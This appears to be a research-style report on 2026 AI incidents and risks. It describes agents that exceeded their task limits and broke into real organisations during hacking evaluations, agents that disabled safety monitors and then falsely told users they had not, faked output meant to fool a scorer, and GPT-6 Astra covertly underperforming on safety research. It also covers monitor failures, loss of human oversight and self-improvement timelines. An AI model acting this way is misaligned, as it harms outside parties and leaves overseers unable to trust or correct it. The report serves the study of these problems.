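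The agents' written reasoning shows that some of them recognised the limits. One noted that attacking another company was "arguably unauthorized" but continued pursuing its goal. Another concluded that it should not harm real systems, but later treated a fellow agent's "GO" message, posted with a six-minute deadline, as permission. The fellow agent had no authority over it. Others refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". Since most of the agents ran on the same model, these differences suggest that small changes in circumstances can decide whether an agent joins in.

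OpenAI thinks its training may have contributed. During one training run for the research model, agents increasingly probed for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and the training process rewarded some of this cheating. The agents also rarely gave up on problems that looked impossible. The company had also left off the protections its customers get. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

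### The Medicare portal

Much less is public about the Australian breach, which happened while an OpenAI agent was researching medicines spending. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says it happened in June and reports that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* describes a "rogue" agent that accessed private data, though apparently not personal medical records.

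The direct harm seems to have been small, but in one respect this case is more worrying than the break-in at Hugging Face. Hacking tests encourage an agent to look for ways past barriers, so it is less surprising when one goes too far. The Australian case shows that an agent can also go too far during an ordinary research task.

### Four break-ins by Claude

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The company began on 23 July and by the next day had found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It initially reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In August it found a fourth case, from January, in logs the first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million logs found nothing else as serious.

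In each case, Anthropic had asked Claude to retrieve a flag from a fictional organisation's computer and told it that this was a simulation without internet access. But a mistake in the test environments, which the security firm Irregular had built, gave Claude internet access, and the instructions didn't limit where it could look.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
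|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared the fictional target's name, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Decided at first that the internet was a replica, then stopped when it realised its mistake |
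| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly explained the signs away |

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed what it had been told. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement, admitting that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now describes the behaviour as misaligned because Claude interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on and was willing to do harm to finish a task.

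The evidence comes mostly from experiments on Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident without the context, the copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised such signs in only about 1 per cent of its actions. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Mythos 5 had been told that the exercise was simulated and had then spent hours in it, which gave it a reason the copies lacked to treat realistic signs as part of the simulation.

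A second experiment kept the context the same and is more convincing. Anthropic replayed the incident from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, yet it went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45 per cent. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the system was real, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative.

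This behaviour seems reckless. Somebody who thinks a malicious program has a 10 per cent chance of reaching real computers should not release it, and Mythos 5 sometimes continued after estimating the chance at about that level. It did mostly stop once no doubt remained. Its fault was taking large risks with other people's systems, and Anthropic found no evidence of a goal beyond the exercise.

Newer models take harmful actions less often, but still too often. In a rebuilt version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could not find a single cause for this behaviour in Mythos 5's training.

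A separate incident makes it harder to blame everything on the open internet connection. On 4 August, AISI reported that during a test it was running, Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### The dispute over "rogue"

The press often calls these agents rogue, as Fortune (2026) did in its account of the Hugging Face break-in. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, object that the word shifts responsibility away from the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They argue that the models followed instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and that the operators had not reliably enforced any boundaries. In an article for the security company Sophos, *When AI doesn't know the target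 is real*, McKerchar similarly calls the case "more of a containment story than an attacker story".

They are right about a lot. With proper isolation, the agents in the Hugging Face case and in Anthropic's four cases would not have reached outsiders. Instructions matter too. When Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 attack with added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead much less often. Talk of a rebellious machine also makes it easy to forget that OpenAI restarted its tests days after its agents brought down an internal server.

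The claim that the models simply did as instructed does not fit the Hugging Face case well. OpenAI had asked each agent to exploit a particular program, but hundreds of them attacked another company, largely to find out how to fool the scorer, and some wrote that this was probably not allowed. Woodward and Rogoyski base their account on OpenAI's July disclosure and the press coverage of it, which came before the agents' reasoning became public.

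Clearer instructions would not fully solve the problem either. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, the model stopped immediately in 90 per cent of replays. If it had taken three more steps after the reminder, it stopped in only 40 per cent. The effect of an instruction can evidently wear off quickly once an agent is working, and the runs in these incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours.

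"Misaligned" is a better word than "rogue" because it doesn't imply that the system had aims of its own. Some agents in the Hugging Face case did drift from their own problems to gathering passwords and access for the group, which comes closer to the popular meaning of "rogue" than anything Anthropic found. Calling a model misaligned doesn't excuse its developer. A company whose training rewards cheating is responsible for the result, just as it is for a badly isolated test.

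Companies have an interest in which explanation people accept, because a test environment is much easier to repair than a model. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes a list of criticisms that includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents resulted from the misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals. That explanation, which the company later walked back, put most of the fault in a test environment.

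### Evidence of concealment

Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide its actions in the four break-ins, though one of its experiments gives a slight reason for doubt. When Anthropic promised in a follow-up question that the operators would not read the answer, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. Anthropic does not consider the effect large.

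Greenblatt reports that OpenAI's agents deliberately falsified some of the recorded output in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators had. The falsifications the investigators saw were obvious trial runs, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic scorer. This is only partly reassuring, because a false record can mislead anyone who reads it later, whatever the agent's aim.

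Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* dates two cases involving ordinary software work to October 3 and 6. In the first, a researcher told an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol not to post messages in the company's chat system while it collected employee feedback. The agent first decided that this rule did not cover alerts from its safety monitor, then decided that it did and had them suppressed. It then told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

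In the second case, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed the monitoring from a program it was moving, although another agent had told it never to do so. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it said no, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). This is the clearest example in these incidents of an agent giving a person a false report, though the agent may have lost track of what it had done, since it had delegated the work to a second agent. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

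### Worse work on safety research

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, is a more systematic study of concealment. OpenAI first noticed the problem on 20 August, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Researchers complained that GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project, which was studying sabotage by AI models, made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

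OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. It changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like research on AI safety and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16 per cent in the capability version. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, showed essentially no gap between the two versions.

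OpenAI removed certain runs from the comparison to see which of them accounted for the difference.

| Runs removed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Open refusals | 5 points |
| Open refusals, and runs where Astra wrote that it would withhold help | 4.7 points |
| All runs where Astra expressed even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

Ethical doubt therefore seems to be connected with the poor work, even when Astra never wrote down a decision to hold back. The doubt may not have caused the poor work, because it may have arisen mostly on tasks that Astra would have done badly anyway. But telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, which also suggests excessive caution. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI found one automatic grader that tended to favour covert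 underperformance, but could not establish that it was the cause.

The innocent explanation is fairly plausible. Safety researchers often make requests that sound harmful, such as asking for help training a model to evade monitors, and an AI that has learned to avoid harmful work may be reluctant to help. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon made this argument in an exchange quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would tell the user it did not want to help. Both points seem right. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research, but a scientist who gets poor work with no explanation may still conclude that a good idea has failed.

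The behaviour also occurs in everyday use, though rarely. Astra explicitly decided in its reasoning to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25 per cent of OpenAI employees' requests about safety and alignment, and in 0.11 per cent of requests about capabilities. A laboratory that made 10,000 safety requests a month would get about 25 such cases, plus any in which the model did not write its decision down.

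### When tests disagree

AISI has tested whether models cheat by exceeding the limits of a task. In its simulated hacking exercises, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. In some runs, Astra invented identities and tried to introduce malicious code into public software projects. It often noted the task's limits in its reasoning and then exceeded them. The behaviour became much less common when AISI specified that everything not listed was out of bounds.

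OpenAI's own test produced the opposite ranking. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible problem and checks whether it attacks anything other than the authorised target. OpenAI reports that Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. The company designed the test after the Hugging Face break-in, while it was also training its models to avoid the same mistakes. Astra may have learned to behave well in that situation without learning to respect limits in general.

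Models also increasingly recognise tests, which makes their results harder to interpret. Transformer reports that Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than Sol did, and that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, thought this made its own tests less useful. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it otherwise would because it is being graded, or worse because nobody can get hurt. When Anthropic's newer models misbehaved in the rebuilt Mythos 5 scenario, they always first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

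Tests of this kind are therefore better at showing that a model can behave a certain way than at predicting how often it will. In a simulation closer to everyday use, with more than 54,000 tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra triggered about half as many serious misalignment warnings as Sol. But these warnings depend on monitors detecting a problem, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed Astra's poor work on safety research.

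The trend in honest reporting is not encouraging. According to OpenAI's own assessment, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the GPT-6.2 models that the company released in November performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

Both companies' tests have also missed serious problems. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 would behave as it did. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not captured.

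### Why METR still judged the risk to be low

In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as "low", having previously rated it "very low". METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in October, agreed with the "low" rating as a best guess. The break-ins are consistent with this rating, since they harmed a few organisations but were far from catastrophic.

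METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

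This rating depends on the limited capability of Anthropic's models as of July, so it can go out of date quickly. AISI's tests show that models' hacking skills are improving fast. If the next models are much more capable and no better behaved, the same recklessness could do far more damage, and Anthropic would need much better evidence about its safeguards and its models' behaviour to justify the same rating.

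## How human control could be lost, and how soon

People could lose control of AI systems that behave exactly as their developers intended. According to NDTV's account of the Turing Institute report, people increasingly hand critical tasks to AI as it improves, and the technology then pushes them out of the loop. The first stage requires only a useful system and an organisation rushing to use it. The second would require a capable system with aims of its own, and none of the 2026 incidents revealed one.

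### Three conditions and a threshold

The institute's test for meaningful control, quoted by NDTV, has three conditions: people must be able to judge the evidence reliably, contest the options and impose a different choice. Each condition can fail while the others hold. Suppose a hospital uses AI to decide which patients have surgery first. If its managers can't tell why the system ranked one patient above another, they can't assess the evidence. If they understand the ranking but have no doctors free to draw up another, they can't properly challenge it. And if theatre bookings and staff rotas all follow the software and nobody remembers how to run them by hand, the managers would struggle to put a better ranking into effect.

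This is much stricter than the usual demand to keep "a human in the loop", which a tired manager would meet by clicking "approve" on every list.

The institute also describes a "critical threshold", which an organisation reaches when keeping human authority means accepting slower decisions or lower measured performance. This is better understood as the point where control starts to involve a trade-off. Taken literally, most organisations crossed it long ago, since requiring a second signature on a large payment also slows the payment down. Whether an organisation keeps control after that point depends on whether it accepts the trade-off, and competition makes that harder because rivals that don't slow down gain time. Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham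 warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

### When agents outpace their reviewers

A hypothetical benefits office has 20 reviewers. Each spends six hours a day checking decisions and needs 15 minutes to check one properly, so together they can check 480 a day. The office then lets AI agents make the decisions, and the number of decisions grows.

| Decisions per day | Share the reviewers can check properly | Time per decision if they sign off every one |
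|---|---|---|
| 480 | 100% | 15 minutes |
| 1,000 | 48% | 7 minutes |
| 4,000 | 12% | 1 minute 48 seconds |
| 16,000 | 3% | 27 seconds |

The office would need about 670 reviewers to check all 16,000 decisions properly. It could instead limit the agents to 480 decisions a day and lose 97 per cent of their output. Signing off each decision in 27 seconds is dangerous because it is the cheapest option and still keeps a human name on every decision.

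Checking a random 3 per cent is much better than that. If the agents normally get 2 per cent of cases wrong, a daily sample of 480 should contain about 10 errors. If the error rate doubled, the sample would contain about 19, and the office would notice within days. Sampling therefore lets the office control the average error rate, provided that reviewers can recognise errors. It does little to prevent a single disastrous decision, which has a 97 per cent chance of falling outside the sample.

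Human review can also lower measured performance, which is a subtler problem than slowing the work down. Suppose the agents get 20 of every 1,000 cases wrong, and reviewers who check all 1,000 overrule them 50 times, correcting 15 errors but reversing 35 good decisions. The office ends up with 40 errors instead of 20, so a manager who looks only at the error rate will conclude that the reviewers should go. Review has drawbacks every month, but most of its benefit comes in the rare month when the agents start failing. If a change in the law some months later makes the agents wrong in 200 of every 1,000 cases, nobody will be left to notice.

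AI companies may face this problem before any benefits office does. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, according to METR's *Notes*. The same number of human reviewers, working at the same speed, could now read only an eighth of that code with the same care. AI can also review code and probably catches many errors, but a reviewing model may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code.

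### Why reviewers accept bad advice

Research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice over one's own judgement, suggests that reviewers may miss mistakes even when they have enough time. These sums do not account for that. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

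Experience helped, but not nearly enough. Delegation also tends to erode experience, because a junior who has always had the machine's answer gets less practice at working without it. The experiment may exaggerate the effect, since the participants knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. It could also understate the effect, because the false suggestions were fairly common, and users have less reason to stay alert when a real system is almost always right.

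Nobody knows how widespread the problem is outside such experiments. The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* says there is no reliable data on how different sectors use advanced AI or what effects it has.

### The dispute over Maven

The most serious recent case in which over-reliance on AI may have played a part comes from the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

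Accounts of what caused the strike differ. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web.

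A pace of a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, is by itself weak evidence that nobody checked them. If each target needed half an hour of an analyst's time, 21 analysts working around the clock could have checked them all, and a large military could assign that many.

The information the analysts had matters more. If the intelligence was out of date, another hour with the same file might not have saved the school, because nobody could reliably assess the evidence. If officers ignored warnings, the chance to challenge the target existed formally but failed in practice. Amodei's point that a human decides mainly concerns the third condition, the power to enforce an alternative. All the public accounts could be partly true, since software can work as designed while people trust it too much. The Pentagon's findings would be most useful if they included how long people spent on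 the target, what they could see and whether anyone objected.

### From one office to a whole society

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues apply similar reasoning to entire societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. Laws and elections matter too, but they work better when the people they protect can also withhold their labour or money. If AI does most of the work, institutions lose a practical reason to do what people want. The effects could also spread, for example if companies that no longer depend on workers use their wealth to shape the law. This could happen without any AI rebelling, and each step may look sensible to the people who take it. Kulveit and colleagues think the eventual loss of human influence could be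 permanent.

The Alan Turing Institute's threshold helps explain why nobody would stop handing control to AI. A company that keeps people in charge at some cost loses business to one that doesn't, and a country may feel the same pressure from its rivals.

One good reply is that voters could tax AI-run companies while they still have the power to do so, and another is that trustworthy AI advisers might warn them early. Countries that live off oil are a rough comparison, because their governments also depend less on their citizens' work. Many are undemocratic, but Norway had strong institutions before it found oil and kept them. This suggests that a country should settle who controls its AI systems before it depends on them.

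### How far AI already improves AI

Delegation to AI can go wrong with today's systems, but the institute's five-year estimate is for the arrival of superintelligence. Neither NDTV nor Qazinform reports a calculation behind that estimate. Evidence from other sources mostly concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human involvement.

The law professor Jonathan Zittrain compares AI self-improvement to a family tree in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026). People ask an AI to create a better AI, then ask that one to create its own successor, and so on. They might also ask each generation to refine what "better" means, which would hand over the aim as well as the work. Later generations could then differ greatly from anything their makers had in mind.

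*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that several leading companies say AI writes most of their new code, but that no disclosed system yet sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

The best outside evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). They are confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain this. They tentatively attribute about 80 per cent of the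 acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). If they are right, the models would have improved only about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help.

The estimate is less reliable than it looks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Lorica notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies.

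The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, pointing out that progress at OpenAI also roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced models trained to reason at length, and that AI agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic may simply have made the same jump a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* supports the link to reasoning models, since it found an acceleration around their arrival on three of its four measures. METR partly agrees about the later jump, because it thinks other factors probably mattered more than AI assistance in late 2025.

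The distinction affects the forecast because a one-off jump leaves a company moving at twice its old speed, while a feedback loop would keep raising the speed.

METR also reports that employees using Anthropic's best internal model rate themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The company isn't moving 12 times as fast, and one possible reason is that AI speeds up only part of the work. If AI made 52 per cent of the work 12 times faster and didn't affect the rest, the whole would go 1.9 times as fast. Even if that 52 per cent took no time at all, the figure would rise only to about 2.1. On these assumptions, the next big gain has to come from the rest of the work, such as choosing which questions to study. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which suggests that it expects AI to take over some of that work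 too. But self-reported productivity is a poor measure, and the employees may well have overestimated theirs.

Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI. He considers it acceptable to use AI as a tool for making better AI, as people have long done, but thinks it would be a bad idea to let AI control the development of its successors without practical human oversight, however useful that was. Using AI as a tool could gradually turn into giving it control, through the same loss of proper review as in the benefits office.

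### What OpenAI's loss curve shows

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the boldest suggestion about timing. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he says an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could conceivably begin as soon as 2027. He thinks it would be similar to what happened in mathematics, where OpenAI began to solve one major open problem after another once it had upgraded to a stronger base model. He also thinks work on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up with the full speed these advances could reach.

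His evidence is a measure called perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss is better. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the model that made the mathematical breakthroughs about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct next token rose from about 37 per cent to 40 and then 47. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 50 per cent for the correct token, but he does not know what those abilities will be.

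In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to the middle of Pachocki's window in about five months, compared with just over three years at the old rate.

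The sevenfold difference overstates how much AI progress has sped up, because the old line understates earlier progress. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved enormously through other kinds of training.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) makes a related objection on Anthropic's behalf. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly the same loss, 0.902 to 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

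The bend in the curve could also have a mundane explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, though it adds that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. The curve is good evidence that progress sped up in 2026, but weak evidence that self-improvement caused it.

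### The forecasters' record

Experts disagree widely about when AI will be able to do AI research by itself. In a simple model that METR published in February 2026, AI research becomes 99 per cent automated around 2032, just outside the Turing's five-year horizon. In November, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation of METR's newer findings puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Superintelligence might come soon after automated research or take much longer, so neither date is a forecast of when it will arrive.

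The recent record of AI forecasts favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but still predicted that AI would reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 per cent by September.

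Todd suggests, as a rule of thumb, that events company leaders expected within 6 months usually took 6 to 18. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, about 16 months from now. If the same ratio applied, the AI researcher would arrive between March 2028 and late 2030, inside the institute's window. But the rule comes from short forecasts made during unusually fast progress, and most of the events Todd scored were easier to define than superintelligence. Zittrain thinks anyone with a firm timetable is "deluded or selling something".

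At least some people inside the companies seem to be worried, not just promoting their products. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies have signed an open letter asking the government to support international tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. These employees know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but they also work among people who expect rapid progress.

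The British government's specialists have now reached a similar view. AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), sent *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 29 November, and Burnham had it published the next day. They write that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They believe, though they "remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also see no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

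None of those statements gives a date or mentions superintelligence. The letter is about whether oversight can keep up with AI capabilities, and oversight could fall behind even if systems remain well short of superintelligence. The letter therefore supports the Turing's warning about losing control more than it supports the five-year estimate. It is also credible because AISI tests the models itself and does not sell any.

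### Whether organisations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's effects to spread only as fast as people and organisations change. Some recent data fits their view. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares popular forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that real work is messier than benchmark tasks, and that the jobs AI can reliably complete are much shorter than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of those jobs also grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail.

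METR found a similar gap in a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, then tried to improve on a recent record, and the best two improved it by about 1 and 1.5 per cent, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR published this in July, and several stronger models have come out since.

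The argument that organisations adopt AI slowly applies well to hospitals and ministries but much less to AI companies, which adopt their own products faster than anyone else and don't need a regulator's permission to let an agent run experiments. A superintelligence could emerge from a few very fast organisations while the rest of the economy still looked ordinary. Slow adoption elsewhere would still offer some protection, but organisations can speed up quickly under pressure. Armies, for example, are usually slow to adopt software, yet Maven was already helping to choose targets on a vast scale.

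On balance, the evidence supports the institute's "realistic possibility" in the everyday sense, because five years is a long time in a field that may have doubled its pace within one. On the intelligence scale, the phrase means nearly even odds, which the evidence published so far neither justifies nor rules out.

### What would move the estimate

Some of the rival explanations make different predictions, so the next year or two should help to separate them.

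| What to watch | Points to an earlier date | Points to a later date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | It falls even faster in 2027, as Pachocki thinks possible | It levels off once OpenAI has caught up, as gw's account implies |
| Anthropic's rate of improvement | It speeds up a second time | It stays at about twice the old rate, as after a one-off jump |
| Open-ended research by agents | Expert reviewers begin to accept the papers | Reviewers keep rejecting them while benchmark scores rise |
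| Length of real tasks inside AI companies | It catches up with the benchmarks | The gap that Naam describes keeps growing |

The first row needs careful reading because, as Pachocki points out, the loss has an unknown floor. Near that floor, the curve would flatten even if the models kept getting much better. Companies would also have to keep publishing. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much research AI does, how much computing power it directs or how many improvements began as its ideas.

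Loss of control by delegation needs different measurements, and organisations can make them now. A benefits office could insert 100 wrong recommendations a year into its reviewers' work and count how many they catch. If that number fell from 80 to 40, the office would be losing control even if the AI agents' overall accuracy had improved. The office could also work without the agents for a day to test whether it can still operate without them.

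## How much AI helps with chemical and biological weapons

A chemical or biological attack needs a person who wants to carry one out, so the danger from AI depends on how much it adds to what that person could already do. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the extra ability someone gains from AI compared with other available help, such as the internet. If a chatbot gives an alarming answer that a search engine would have found in ten minutes, the uplift is close to zero.

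To help a novice copy a known weapon, AI would have to supply the basic skills the novice lacks. An expert trying to create a new weapon already has those skills but may need specialist knowledge that only a few people in the world have. The best public experiment tested novices and found that AI helped them little, but it used models from mid-2025. The evidence on experts is less direct and became more worrying during 2026.

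### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a trial of 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet, so that comparing the groups would show how much difference AI made.

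The participants worked alone in a real laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together imitated the process of making a virus. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to work out what to do and which supplies to ask for. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

| Result | Internet and AI | Internet only |
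|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (the main measure) | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the easiest core task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main measure, four people succeeded with AI and five without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group did better on most other measures. Its lead on the easiest core task was not quite statistically significant among all participants, but was among regular attenders. AI users also completed that task about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the AI group.

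Those steps are not independent, since anyone who reaches a later step has passed the earlier ones. Even so, the pattern suggests a small real benefit. In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

### What the result rules out

The researchers designed the trial expecting about 19 per cent of participants to complete the core tasks without AI and 40 per cent with it. Only nine people did so, far fewer than expected, so the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. By the researchers' statistical test, 13 AI users would have had to succeed, against 5 of the others, for the difference to be significant. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the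 effect.

The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make most novices competent at laboratory work. Even at the top of the plausible range, only about 17 per cent would have completed the core tasks. But the result does not rule out that the models doubled the share of novices who could do so, which could matter a great deal.

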